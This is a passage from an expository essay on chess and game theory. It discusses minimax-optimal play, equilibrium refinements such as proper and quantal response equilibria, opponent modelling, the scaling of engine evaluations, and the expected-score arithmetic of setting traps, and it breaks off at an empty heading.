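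Bertrand and colleagues compared individual players, using 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. They fitted each player with a strength and a "consistency", which controls how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the fitted pattern was fully transitive. Such pairs are a small and unusual sample, but the result suggests that cycles matter little among strong human players. A perfect player who breaks ties at random would still be unusual in this pool, because it would have the highest strength but extremely low consistency, and a single rating has to combine the two.

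### What a rating for perfect play would have to specify

A meaningful rating would require a rule for choosing among drawing moves, a list of opponents, and the number of games against each. It would also require set time limits, since opponents with more time to think make fewer mistakes, and set starting positions. Today's best engines make almost no mistakes that a perfect player could punish when games begin from the usual position. But if the opening were theoretically won for White, a perfect player with Black would gain at least half a point every time the engine gave up the win.

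A perfect player's rating also depends on whether the player may use knowledge of the opponent. cosmobobak guessed that, against Stockfish, a perfect player who chooses arbitrarily among minimax-optimal moves and a player who always maximizes its expected score would be thousands of points apart. The gap could even be infinite, because no finite rating lead corresponds to a score of 100%. If an engine always plays the same move in the same position, an opponent who knows one winning game against it with each colour can reach that score by repeating those games forever.

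## What does game theory advise against an opponent who errs?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that minimax-optimal strategies, which they called good, would not usually take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In their 1944 book they described these strategies as perfect for defence but not designed for attack, and they thought a theory of attack would need essentially new ideas.

Matching Pennies shows the risk of exploiting an opponent's errors. Suppose one player scores 1 for guessing the other's coin correctly and 0 otherwise. Guessing at random scores ½ on average against any opponent. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, always guessing heads raises the average to 0.6. But an opponent who anticipates this can show tails every time, leaving the guesser with 0.

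Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, concluded that any strategy for beating the game-theoretic value must contain some model of the opponent, even if the player is unaware of it. When chess players call a drawn position "better" for one side, they often mean that the other side has more ways to go wrong. Jansen traced the idea to Emanuel Lasker, world champion around 1900, and noted that Luce and Raiffa had discussed it in their 1957 game theory textbook.

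### Should a player assume that the opponent is rational?

In 1982 the journal *Management Science* printed an exchange on where a player's expectations about the opponent should come from. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated the opponent's next move like any other uncertain event. A player should put a probability on each possible move, using whatever evidence is available, and then choose the strategy with the highest expected utility. (In chess, expected score can stand in for expected utility.)

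These probabilities are *subjective*, meaning that they express one person's degree of belief and need not come from a long series of trials. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had preferred to define probability as a long-run frequency (the passage appears at the head of the paper in the reprint by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999). Such a frequency is hard to obtain for one opponent's reply in a position that has never occurred before.

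This approach doesn't tell a player which probabilities to assign. *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (Levi, 1998) summarizes the argument that it is an empirical question whether the other players are rational, and whether they think their opponents are. So two players could each act rationally on their own beliefs without reaching a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In two-player zero-sum games, the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax-optimal strategies.

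In the small tree from the first section, "Press, then Convert" had an expected score of 0.6, and the expected score of Gamble was the probability that Black misses the refutation. Suppose White thinks Black is equally likely to be a player who misses it 30% of the time or one who misses it 80% of the time. Gamble then has an expected score of 0.55, so White should press. White's uncertainty about which kind of player Black is makes no difference in a single game, because Gamble's expected score depends only on the average probability of a miss.

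Kadane and Larkey thought the distinction between single and repeated games deserved more attention than it got, and the example shows why. If the two players will meet at least three times, White should start with Gamble. This lowers White's expected score in the first game by 0.05 points. But if Gamble wins, Black is more likely to be the weaker player, and White's expected score from gambling again rises to about 0.66. If it loses, White can go back to pressing. Knowing the first result raises White's expected score by about 0.035 points in each later game, so two later games are enough to make up the 0.05 points. The calculation assumes that Black doesn't study the refutation between games.

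In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, the game theorist John Harsanyi objected that equilibrium concepts describe rational play among people who expect each other to be rational, and that rejecting these concepts throws away an important piece of information. He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations about each other even when they don't expect complete rationality.

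Kadane and Larkey would let a player who has good reason to think the opponent is rational take that into account when setting the probabilities, but they deny that the player must assume it. Their disagreement with Harsanyi is therefore mostly about the starting point. Harsanyi would begin by assuming a rational opponent and then adjust, while Kadane and Larkey would begin with evidence about the particular opponent.

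Harsanyi's starting point is strongest in a zero-sum game against an opponent known to be rational. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* gives a short argument, which it likens to von Neumann and Morgenstern's own. Black can hold White to the value of the game by playing a minimax-optimal strategy, so if Black judges the situation correctly and acts on that judgement, Black will never accept a line of play that gives White more. White therefore can't expect more than the value from any strategy, and a minimax-optimal strategy guarantees that much.

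The argument works for Matching Pennies against a shrewd opponent, but its premise that the opponent is rational, in the sense of always judging correctly, fails in chess. Black would have to know which moves draw, and no human does, not even an intelligent, well-prepared grandmaster.

The economist Jörn Rothe argues that a player who dislikes uncertainty should play minimax, aiming for the best worst case, against a non-rational opponent if no theory or observed regularity narrows down what that opponent might do. If the opponent might be rational, the player weighs both possibilities and assumes the worst case only for a non-rational opponent. Chess players are rarely in this position, because they know that beginners overlook long combinations more often than short ones, and they can usually look up an opponent's earlier games.

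Later work in the spirit of Kadane and Larkey also uses the opponent's reasoning. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes a method in which an analyst solves the problem from the opponent's side, assigning probabilities to the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and way of thinking. This gives a probability for each of the opponent's actions, and the analyst then chooses the best response. The calculation therefore includes Harsanyi's information, but the answer is only as good as the probabilities the analyst assigns.

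### Allowing for small mistakes

Other game theorists kept the equilibrium approach and tried to choose among equilibria by assuming that players occasionally make mistakes. Their methods are called *equilibrium refinements*. Subgame perfection allowed both "Trade, then Convert" and "Press, then Convert" in the small tree, and refinements address the choice between them.

A fairly weak requirement, that players avoid weakly dominated strategies, is enough to settle this case. A strategy is *weakly dominated* if another strategy does at least as well against everything the opponent might do and better against something. "Trade, then Convert" always scores ½. "Press, then Convert" also scores ½ if Black holds, but scores 1 if Black slips, so it weakly dominates "Trade, then Convert". *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) uses almost the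 same example of an equilibrium that is subgame-perfect but not sensible.

Reinhard Selten's *trembling-hand perfection*, from 1975, gives the same answer by allowing for mistakes. Every player must choose every available move with at least some tiny probability, as if a hand might tremble over the board. A pair of strategies is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these altered games as the tiny probabilities shrink to zero. In the small tree, Black now slips with some probability *s* after Press. White sometimes slips too and plays Coast, but pressing scores more than ½ for every positive *s*, so White always plays Press in the limit.

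Players who follow Selten's definition in a game tree allow for their own future slips as well as the opponent's. This makes sense for a human, who may prefer a quiet draw to a sharp position where either side could blunder, but a player who never errs does not need to allow for its own slips. In Eric van Damme's *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, from 1984, each player allows for the opponent's mistakes but not for their own later ones. Miltersen and Sørensen point out that a quasi-perfect strategy is never weakly dominated.

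### Which mistakes should a player prepare for?

Trembling-hand perfection does not specify the relative likelihood of different mistakes. In the following game, the opponent chooses a column and pays the amount shown. Big and Little are mistakes, since the opponent could choose Safe and pay nothing. The last column gives the average gain from a mistake if the opponent is equally likely to choose Big or Little.

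| Player's strategy | Safe | Big | Little | Average gain per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Every mixture of A and B guarantees 0, the value of the game, so every mixture is minimax-optimal. If the two mistakes are equally likely, A is best. If Little is more than twice as likely as Big, B is best. If it is exactly twice as likely, all mixtures do equally well. Selten's definition allows any of these ratios, so it accepts every mixture.

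Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium*, from 1978, adds the assumption that players make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. Suppose both players give every strategy some positive probability. If strategy *x* is a better reply than strategy *y* to what the other player is doing, then *y*'s probability must be at most ε times *x*'s. A proper equilibrium is a limit of pairs of mixed strategies that meet these conditions as ε shrinks to zero.

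If the player in the table's game chooses A with probability *p*, the opponent loses 2*p* on average by playing Big and 1 − *p* by playing Little. When *p* is above 1/3, Big is the worse mistake, so it becomes vanishingly rare compared with Little, and the player should switch to B. When *p* is below 1/3, Little becomes vanishingly rare compared with Big, and the player should switch to A. The only stable choice is *p* = 1/3, where the opponent loses 2/3 by either mistake.

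Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, had published a procedure that leads to the same mixture in *Games of Strategy* (1961). It works in rounds:

1. Find all of the player's minimax-optimal strategies.
2. Find the opponent's mistakes, meaning the choices against which at least one of those strategies earns more than the value.
3. Assume the opponent will make one of these mistakes, and keep only the strategies that maximize the smallest gain.
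4. Repeat with the remaining strategies and the mistakes that can still be punished further. Stop when the remaining strategies all do equally well.

In the example, all mixtures survive step 1, and step 2 identifies Big and Little. In step 3, the smallest gain is the lower of 2*p* and 1 − *p*, which is highest at *p* = 1/3. Van Damme later proved that if both players use Dresher's procedure, the result is a proper equilibrium.

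Dresher's procedure therefore applies minimax reasoning a second time, to the opponent's mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen defend this by imagining an opponent who can't avoid all mistakes but can choose which ones to train against. If a player always chooses A, the opponent will work on avoiding Big, and the player will gain nothing from the opponent's weakness at Little. They compare this with the advice that expert chess players should vary their openings.

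The comparison is reasonable for professionals who study each other's games. Against a casual opponent who hasn't studied the player's games, the mixture loses a third of the available gain when the two mistakes are equally common. Kadane and Larkey's player would first ask how common each mistake is.

Proper equilibrium also assumes that a player who has just erred will be careful from then on. Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate this with Matching Pennies on Christmas morning. Bob hides a penny, and Alice keeps it if she guesses which side is up. Bob can give her a second penny before she guesses, though he should never do so. Gambit, a program for analysing games, produced a strategy in which Alice guesses at random if she gets no gift but always guesses heads if she gets one.

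This is minimax-optimal, because after a gift Alice gets at least one penny, more than the game's value of half a penny. It is even quasi-perfect, since Bob might be more likely to give the gift by mistake when the penny shows heads. But Alice could have guaranteed an average of one and a half pennies by continuing to guess at random. The proper equilibrium requires random guessing, on the assumption that Bob, despite his mistake, would exploit any bias in her guesses.

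That is a safe way to treat Bob, but it ignores what his gift suggests about how he will play later. In chess, a player who has just left a queen undefended is probably weak, tired or short of time, and is more likely than before to blunder again. An opponent who takes this evidence into account would take more risks after such a blunder.

### Refinements in solved games

Proper equilibria are hard to compute because players have so many strategies. A player with two choices in each of 50 positions has 2⁵⁰ strategies, about a million billion, and Myerson's definition compares whole strategies by how much payoff they lose. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle in game trees. It says that methods for computing proper equilibria usually rely on sorting the strategies, and that the one exception is Miltersen and Sørensen's work on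 two-player zero-sum games.

For games like chess, with perfect information, their method is a small extension of backward induction. Besides its value, each position gets a figure for how much the player stands to gain from a mistake:

- Where the opponent is to move, it is the smallest gain available from any mistake, made now or later.
- Where the player is to move, only moves that preserve the value and leave the opponent room to err count. Each gets a probability inversely proportional to its gain.

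Suppose the player has two moves, one that would gain 1 from a mistake and one that would gain 2. The inverses of these gains are 1 and ½, so the moves get probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, as in the table above. In the small chess-like tree, Trade gives Black no chance to err and gets probability 0.

Miltersen and Sørensen applied the method to tic-tac-toe and found that X should open in the centre with probability 1/13, which is less than the 1/9 from choosing a square at random. Against the O described earlier, who takes the centre whenever it is free, X's expected score is then 27/52, or about 0.519, even lower than from a random opening. The refinement protects X against an opponent who has prepared for X's favourite opening, but this O has not prepared for any particular opening.

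The method also considers only the smallest mistake in each position, and that mistake is the same size whether one of the eight replies loses or seven do. So X can learn little from the probabilities about which opening is hardest to answer.

Refinements matter more in poker, where programs have long used linear programming to find minimax-optimal strategies. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, note that Alex Selby got senseless recommendations of the Christmas-morning kind when he computed a strategy for a form of Texas hold'em. Like "Press, then Coast", such a strategy is minimax-optimal but can fail to profit from the opponent's mistakes. Backward induction avoids this, but the linear program solves the whole game at once, and its solution need not prescribe sensible play in situations that a perfect opponent would never allow.

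Miltersen and Sørensen began to fix this in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* by altering the linear programs so that players act sensibly even in situations that arise only by mistake. Their later method finds a proper equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game tree in which the players never forget what they knew or did. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the tree. *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (Hansen and Lund, 2021) gives a polynomial-time method for finding a quasi-proper equilibrium, a refinement that combines Myerson's idea with van Damme's.

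These methods were slow to reach working programs. In *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (2018), Gabriele Farina, Nicola Gatti and Tuomas Sandholm wrote that no known algorithm for trembling-hand refinements worked beyond toy examples, and presented an exact one that was several orders of magnitude faster. Libratus, the program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, approximated a Nash equilibrium without any refinement.

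### Chess with random slips

A participant in the online discussion of perfect play proposed bringing trembling hands to chess with *epsilon-chess*, in which each move a player chooses has a tiny probability ε of being replaced by a random legal move. The best strategy for epsilon-chess can also be used in ordinary chess to break ties between drawing moves.

Let *V*(P) be White's expected score from position P in epsilon-chess. When White is to move,

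*V*(P) = (1 − ε) × (highest *V* among the next positions) + ε × (average *V* among the next positions)

When Black is to move, the lowest *V* replaces the highest. If ε is very small, a position that is drawn in ordinary chess scores close to ½ + *c*ε, and *c* breaks ties between such positions. Along the line both players intend to play, *c* is the sum of the average damage a random move would do to Black's result on each of Black's turns, minus the sum of the average damage a random move would do to White's result on each of White's turns.

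In the small tree, Trade ends the game, so its *c* is 0. After Press, Black has two replies, one of which loses half a point, so the average loss, *c*, is ¼. With ε at 1%, Press scores about 0.5025 and Trade 0.5.

The participant guessed that this strategy would score better against Stockfish than arbitrary minimax-optimal play. cosmobobak agreed, and expected that a version assuming only the opponent can err would do even better, because it would not guard needlessly against its own mistakes. Nobody has tested either prediction, since both strategies require the exact values of chess positions.

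Tic-tac-toe is small enough to work out by hand. The table assumes that only O can make mistakes and that X plays the line with the highest *c*. It shows how many of O's possible replies lose on each turn.

| X's opening | O's first turn | Second | Third | Fourth | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 of 8 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1.29 |
| Corner | 7 of 8 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1.23 |

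Each losing reply lowers O's score by half a point, so *c* is half the sum of the four fractions. The centre ranks above both the corner and the edge. This tie-break therefore always opens in the centre, whereas the proper equilibrium seldom does. The corner was best against an O who chooses only the first reply at random.

The centre does best here because O can go wrong on all four of its turns. But on the last three, O only has to block a line that X is threatening to complete, which anyone but a young child would almost always do. Assuming that slips are uniformly random makes a position look dangerous if most legal moves lose, even when the right move is obvious.

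The same would happen in chess. Suppose White captures Black's queen, and 29 of Black's 30 legal moves lose because they fail to recapture. A random move loses Black 0.48 points on average. In another position, 25 of the 30 moves hold the draw, but the five that lose include the two that most players would consider first. A random move there loses only 0.08 points on average. In epsilon-chess, the first position is therefore nearly six times as dangerous for Black on that turn, although almost every human would find the recapture and many would go wrong in the second position. A player following this rule might therefore exchange pieces eagerly, simplifying the game and making real mistakes less likely.

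Letting ε shrink to zero creates a separate limitation. A move that turns a draw into a loss gives up half a point, while the opponent's errors can win back only an amount proportional to ε. Once ε is small enough, no such move is worth playing, so the strategy can choose Press over Trade but never Gamble. The other refinements have the same limitation because they all select from minimax-optimal strategies.

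Keeping ε fixed would remove the guarantee, but the random slips would still be unrealistic. If ε is 1%, a player who makes 40 moves has a 33% chance of making at least one random move, and most of those would be crude blunders that strong players almost never make.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

In *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players make mistakes at a realistic frequency, and mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. In its most common form, a player chooses an option with expected payoff *u* with probability proportional to exp(λ*u*). The parameter λ measures how closely the player responds to differences in payoff. All options are equally likely at λ = 0, and the player's choices approach perfect responses as λ grows. In equilibrium, both players choose this way, and each player's expected payoffs account for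 the other's errors.

The game with Big and Little shows how this relates to the refinements. Suppose only the opponent is noisy, and the player responds as well as possible. Big has probability proportional to exp(−2λ*p*) and Little to exp(−λ(1 − *p*)). The player is willing to mix A and B only if Little is exactly twice as likely as Big, which gives

*p* = 1/3 + (ln 2) / (3λ)

At λ = 10, the player chooses A with probability 0.36, close to Dresher's 1/3. At λ = 1, the probability is 0.56. When λ is below about 0.35, the formula gives more than 1, so the player always chooses A, as they would against an opponent whose two mistakes are equally likely. Dresher's mixture therefore suits an opponent who almost never errs and is very sensitive to how much a mistake loses. Against a clumsier opponent, the player should try for the larger prize more often.

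Because the mistakes don't vanish, the move with the highest expected score in this model can also be one that gives up value. In the small tree, that move is never Gamble. Black loses a whole point by missing the refutation and half a point by slipping after Press, so Black misses the refutation less often, and Gamble scores at most ½. But suppose Black has nine ways to miss the refutation and still only one way to find it. At λ = 1, Gamble scores 0.77 and Press 0.69. At λ = 2, Black is more careful, and Press scores higher again, by 0.63 to 0.55.

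The model's weakness in chess is its assumption that players respond to how much a mistake changes the game's true value. In a drawn position, every losing move gives up exactly half a point, whether it leaves a piece undefended or allows a winning manoeuvre 30 moves long. With exact values as payoffs, the formula makes both mistakes equally likely. Distinguishing them would require payoffs that reflect what a human can see at the board, and setting those payoffs requires evidence about the moves people play.

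## How can good play be defined when players make mistakes?

One answer is to judge each move by its expected score against the particular opponent, which means giving up the minimax guarantee. In the online discussion of perfect play, cosmobobak offered this as a second meaning of "optimal chess", alongside minimax-optimal play. Tuned, the invented player who makes losing moves that one particular engine won't refute, is optimal in this sense against that engine. A player who is optimal in this sense also steers towards the positions that the opponent plays worst.

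The calculation needs an *opponent model*, an estimate of how likely the opponent is to play each move in each position. Let π(*m*) be the probability that the opponent plays move *m*. Schmid's procedure for finding a best response then gives the expected score *E*(P) of each position P, working backwards from the end of the game:

- If the game is over, *E*(P) is the result: 1, ½ or 0.
- If the player is to move, *E*(P) is the highest *E* among the next positions.
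- If the opponent is to move, *E*(P) is the sum of π(*m*) × *E*(position after *m*) over all legal moves *m*.

Minimax is the special case in which the model assigns probability 1 to the opponent playing perfectly. If the model is accurate, *E*(P) can never be lower than the game-theoretic value, because the player can always follow a minimax-optimal strategy.

A model of the opponent helps only in drawn and lost positions, because a won position already has the maximum value of 1. Jansen uses this distinction to divide a game into phases. In the *speculative phase*, a player tries to induce a mistake and has to judge which positions the opponent will find difficult. The *technical phase* begins once the player can calculate a forced result, after which the opponent's habits no longer matter.

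The definition treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed. One participant in the discussion objected that an opponent who can see the player's strategy may react to it, and imagined one who plays perfectly against anyone following a particular method and resigns against everyone else. Against such an opponent, the result depends on the player's choice of method, not on choosing the best move in each position. cosmobobak replied that this makes no difference against Stockfish, which doesn't adjust its moves to the person it is playing. Human opponents do adjust; a grandmaster who knows that a rival likes traps, for example, will look for them.

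Jansen classifies situations by how well the player knows the game and how well the player knows the opponent. The calculation above needs complete knowledge of both. With a tablebase, only the opponent's probabilities are missing. In an ordinary game of chess against a human, the player has to estimate everything, so the definition, like minimax, identifies the best move but gives no practical way to find it.

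### Michie's second number

Chess writers mark good moves with "!", brilliant moves with "!!", mistakes with "?" and blunders with "??". They use "!?" for interesting moves and "?!" for dubious ones. Game-theoretic values allow fewer distinctions. A move either preserves the value or worsens it by half a point or a whole point, so "!" could only mean that the player hadn't made a mistake.

In *A Theory of Evaluative Comments in Chess with a Note on Minimaxing* (1981), Donald Michie tried to give exact meanings to the terms chess commentators use, such as when they distinguish a "drawn" position from a "balanced" one, a "decisive" advantage from a "slight" one, and an "inaccuracy" from a "mistake". He used a model of fallible play to give each position an *expected utility* in addition to its game-theoretic value. Many of the commentators' terms correspond to combinations of these two numbers.

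The small tree from the first section illustrates the idea, with expected score as the second number. Black again errs one time in five after Press and misses the refutation of Gamble seven times in ten.

| White's move | Value after the move | Expected score | What a commentator might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | ½ | 0.6 | the most precise move |
| Trade | ½ | 0.5 | an inaccuracy: draws too easily |
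| Gamble | 0 | 0.7 | unsound, but the best practical chance |

The two numbers could also be used to distinguish "drawn" from "balanced". The position after Press is drawn, but it isn't balanced because White has the better chances. If White can win a position only by a manoeuvre that no human would find, the position isn't drawn, but it may be balanced in practice.

Michie proposed that computers could use the same model to choose their moves, and argued with good reason that it was easier to justify than the minimax model behind the best programs of the day. The guarantee behind minimax holds for exact values, but a chess program has to stop searching long before the end of the game and apply minimax to estimates. It therefore already has an opponent model, which treats the opponent as a copy of the program that will choose whichever reply looks best by the program's own estimates. Jansen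 calls this the identity assumption and traces it to Shannon's 1950 paper.

That model is quite accurate when two top engines play each other, which may be one reason it has lasted. Replacing it requires probabilities for the opponent's mistakes, which are hard to obtain. Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* defines a range of artificial endgame players whose competence runs from random to optimal. A player with a tablebase can use them to choose between equally optimal moves, judge a position's difficulty, or assess a real opponent.

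### What does an engine's score mean?

Engines traditionally measured positions in pawns, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Today the scores stand for winning chances, and Stockfish's documentation defines +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning. A score of 0.00 means both sides have the same small chance of winning and a draw is almost certain. The developers fitted this scale to games between equally strong copies of Stockfish, with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. According to the documentation, even a negative score could lead to a win against a weak opponent.

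As the engine changes, the developers refit the scale. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), from a site that tests new builds of Stockfish, includes the details of a refit on 1 September 2026. It used 109 million positions from about two million games between versions of almost equal strength. A position that Stockfish had previously scored at 0.78 now scores about 1.00, although the engine plays exactly as before. With roughly three quarters of the material still on the board, the chance of winning from a score of *x* pawns is now approximately

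*W*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − *x*) / 0.2))

The chance of losing is *W*(−*x*), and the remaining games are draws. At 0.00, each side wins 0.7% of games and 98.7% are drawn.

Lichess uses a much flatter curve, which it based on games between human players rated around 2300. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a paper on chess commentary by language models, gives the formula, which simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.368*x*))

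Despite its name, this is best read as an expected score, since it gives 50% for a level position even though some games from there will be drawn.

| Engine score | Expected score when Stockfish plays itself | Expected score on the Lichess curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| +1.00 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| +1.50 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| +3.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The comparison is rough because Stockfish's pawn unit has changed between versions, but the difference at +1.50 is large. Stockfish wins such positions against itself nearly every time, while on the Lichess curve the side with the advantage scores only 0.63.

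Even the human curve applies only to players of similar strength. *Depth of satisficing* (2015), a blog post on modelling players' choices, reports that a substantial difference in rating shifts the curve strongly to one side. Under the Elo formula, a 200-point lead multiplies the odds by about 3.2, and a 3.1-pawn advantage has the same effect on the Lichess curve. If the two effects simply combine, a player three pawns down against someone rated 200 points lower still has about an even chance.

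The same post discusses a 2012 paper by Amir Ban, a co-creator of the program Deep Junior. Ban argued that an engine is strongest when the evaluations in its search follow the curve that relates positions to results. On that view, tying scores to winning chances improves the engine's play as well as making its output easier to read.

An expected score still doesn't show how likely a draw is, which matters to players. A position with only the two kings is always drawn, while a wild position might produce equal numbers of wins and losses and no draws, but both have an expected score of 0.5. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains how Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns by playing itself, came to distinguish such positions. Its early networks counted a draw as half a win, so their output was an expected score. Networks since July 2019 have predicted the chances of a win, a draw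 and a loss separately.

Websites use scores like these to automatically apply labels such as "blunder", which Stockfish itself does not provide. *Hallucinations on the Board* explains that the drop in evaluation, measured in pawns, works badly for this purpose because giving up a pawn's worth of advantage can lose a level game but hardly matters in an overwhelmingly won one. On the Lichess curve, going from 0.00 to −1.00 reduces Win% by 9 points, while going from +10.00 to +9.00 reduces it by only 1.

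These labels put Michie's idea into everyday use, but they use one number where Michie used two, and they assume a typical opponent rather than a particular one. They also compare each move with the engine's first choice, so no move can rate higher than that choice. Gamble would therefore count as a mistake even against a player who was certain to fall for it. *Hallucinations on the Board* adds that human annotators routinely disagree with the engine in borderline cases, often for sound practical reasons.

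### When is a trap worth setting?

Suppose that White has two moves in a drawn position. The quiet move keeps the draw and wins if Black goes wrong later, which has probability *q*. The trap wins if Black falls into it, which has probability *t*, and loses otherwise. The expected scores are

- quiet move: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × ½ = ½ + *q*/2
- trap: *t* × 1 + (1 − *t*) × 0 = *t*

The trap is therefore better only if *t* > ½ + *q*/2. Even if Black never errs after the quiet move, the trap has to work more than half the time, because White risks half a point to gain half a point.

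*q* is easy to underestimate because it covers all the rest of the game. If Black makes a losing mistake on 2% of moves and the game lasts another 40 moves, the chance of at least one such mistake is 55%. If White punishes every mistake and makes none, the trap has to work 78% of the time to be worth setting. A strong player facing a much weaker one usually does better to wait.

On the other hand, a failed trap doesn't always lose. If Black sees through it, Black still has to win the game, and may manage only a draw. Let *c* be the probability that Black goes on to win. The trap's expected score is now *t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)/2, and it beats the quiet move if

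*t* > (*c* + *q*) / (1 + *c*)

With *q* = 0.2, a trap that loses whenever it fails must work 60% of the time. If Black wins only 60% of the games in which the trap fails, the trap needs to work only 50% of the time.

The tournament situation can matter as much as the opponent. If a draw is worth *d* to White, where *d* need not be ½, the trap is better when *t* > *d* + *q*(1 − *d*). A player who must win the last game to save a match has *d* = 0, so the trap is better if it wins more often than the quiet move. If a draw is enough, *d* = 1 and the trap can't be better, because *t* would have to exceed 1.

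Top players can prepare such decisions at home. A comment under *Objectively worse but practically better* (2021), a blog post about a move from the world championship, explains that everyone now has the same strong engines, so a very strong move is unlikely to surprise anybody. Players therefore look for difficult moves that the computer doesn't recommend, and often accept a slightly worse position if the surprise is big enough. In the formula, surprise raises *t*, and choosing an only slightly worse move reduces what White loses if Black answers well.

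The calculation is different in a lost position. Suppose patient defence saves a draw for White with probability *q*, giving an expected score of *q*/2. A trap that saves a draw with probability *t* has an expected score of *t*/2, so it is better when *t* > *q*. If White wins whenever Black falls into the trap, the expected score is *t*, and the trap is better when *t* > *q*/2. Because White already loses against correct play, even a trap that works one time in twenty is better than a defence that never works.

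Minimax does not distinguish between moves that all lose, and the usual tie-break, delaying mate as long as possible, can do harm. Jansen mentions programs that gave up material for no apparent reason, to avoid a mate that their opponents could not have found.

But patient defence may offer more chances than it seems to. If Black has to solve ten problems in a row and fails each one 5% of the time, White saves the draw about 40% of the time. A single trap that saves the draw 30% of the time is worse, even if it looks more dangerous.

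### How good do the predictions have to be?

So far we have assumed that White knows *t* and *q*. Jansen used a simple model to work out how accurate a player's predictions must be before it makes sense to act on them.

The player in the model knows the exact value of every position and always has two moves, a correct one and a small concession. After either move, the opponent also has two options, and chooses the mistaken one with probability *p*. The player predicts each reply, and each prediction is wrong with probability *e*. The ratio of the opponent's mistake to the player's concession is λ.

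Jansen compared always playing the correct move with playing whichever move would turn out better if the player's predictions were right. If λ is greater than 1, the two strategies differ only when the player predicts a correct reply to the correct move and a mistake in reply to the concession. Whether to concede then depends on how far the player can trust those two predictions.

The player predicts a mistake with total probability *s* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, where the first part covers real mistakes and the second covers false alarms. By Bayes' rule:

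- After a predicted mistake, the opponent really errs with probability *p*(1 − *e*)/*s*.
- After a predicted correct reply, the opponent errs anyway with probability *pe*/(1 − *s*).

The concession raises the chance of a mistake from the second probability to the first. It pays if this increase, multiplied by the size of the mistake, is greater than the concession itself:

λ × [ *p*(1 − *e*)/*s* − *pe*/(1 − *s*) ] > 1

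Jansen writes the condition equivalently as λ > *s*(1 − *s*) / ((1 − 2*e*)*p*(1 − *p*)). If the opponent errs half the time, it reduces to λ > 1/(1 − 2*e*). A player whose predictions are wrong 20% of the time needs the opponent's mistakes to be at least 1.7 times as large as the concession. If the predictions are wrong 40% of the time, the mistakes must be five times as large.

The next table keeps the prediction error at 20% and varies the opponent.

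| How often the opponent errs | Chance of an error after a predicted mistake | Chance of an error after a predicted correct reply | λ must be greater than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 69% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| 33% | 67% | 11% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 31% | 3% | 3.6 |

Most mistakes predicted for the most accurate opponent don't happen, because that opponent makes so many correct replies that can be wrongly predicted as mistakes. The weakest opponent's mistakes are easy to predict, but that opponent would probably have erred after the correct move too, so giving up the correct move gains little.

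Jansen summed up the model in five rules:

1. Speculation can't pay unless the opponent's mistakes are larger than the player's concessions.
2. It pays exactly when the condition above holds.
3. It never pays if the predictions are no better than a coin toss, or if the opponent always errs or never does.
4. It is most likely to pay against opponents of intermediate strength whose moves the player can predict well.
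5. If several moves are equally good, the player should always use the predictions to choose between them, provided they are right more than half the time.

The fifth rule follows because a player gives up nothing by choosing between tied moves. It applies directly to the choice among drawing moves, where even rather poor predictions would improve on a random choice.

The first four rules can be quite restrictive against real opponents. In 24 games with king and queen against king and rook, Jansen found that masters and grandmasters made a mistake about once every three moves and that an average mistake delayed the win by 2.24 moves. Jansen estimated the prediction error for human play in this ending at between 15% and 40%. At 15%, the defender could justify shortening its resistance by up to 1.5 moves in the hope of a mistake. At 40%, it could justify only 0.4 of a move, which rules out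 speculation because the smallest possible concession is one move. A one-move concession stops being worthwhile at a prediction error of about 26%.

Jansen's model assumes that the opponent's mistake is equally large after either move. In a drawn position, this would rule out traps, because White's concession turns a draw into a loss, which is half a point, and Black's mistake after a quiet move is also half a point, so λ is 1. A trap can work because Black's mistake after it is larger, turning a win into a loss. If that mistake is worth a whole point, the condition is again *t* > ½ + *q*/2, where *t* and *q* are now the two probabilities in the table.

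By that test, the trap is the better choice against the first three opponents but not against the most accurate one. However, if the weakest opponent has just one more chance to go wrong after the quiet move, *q* rises from 69% to 97%, and the quiet move becomes the better choice.

Some of the model's other simplifications also matter. Jansen acknowledges that players who err more often probably make worse mistakes too, and that predicting the opponent's moves takes time away from evaluating the position. But the model may also understate the case for speculation, because it ignores the possibility that inferior moves lead to unfamiliar positions, where the opponent is more likely to go wrong.

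### Adapting with and without a losing risk

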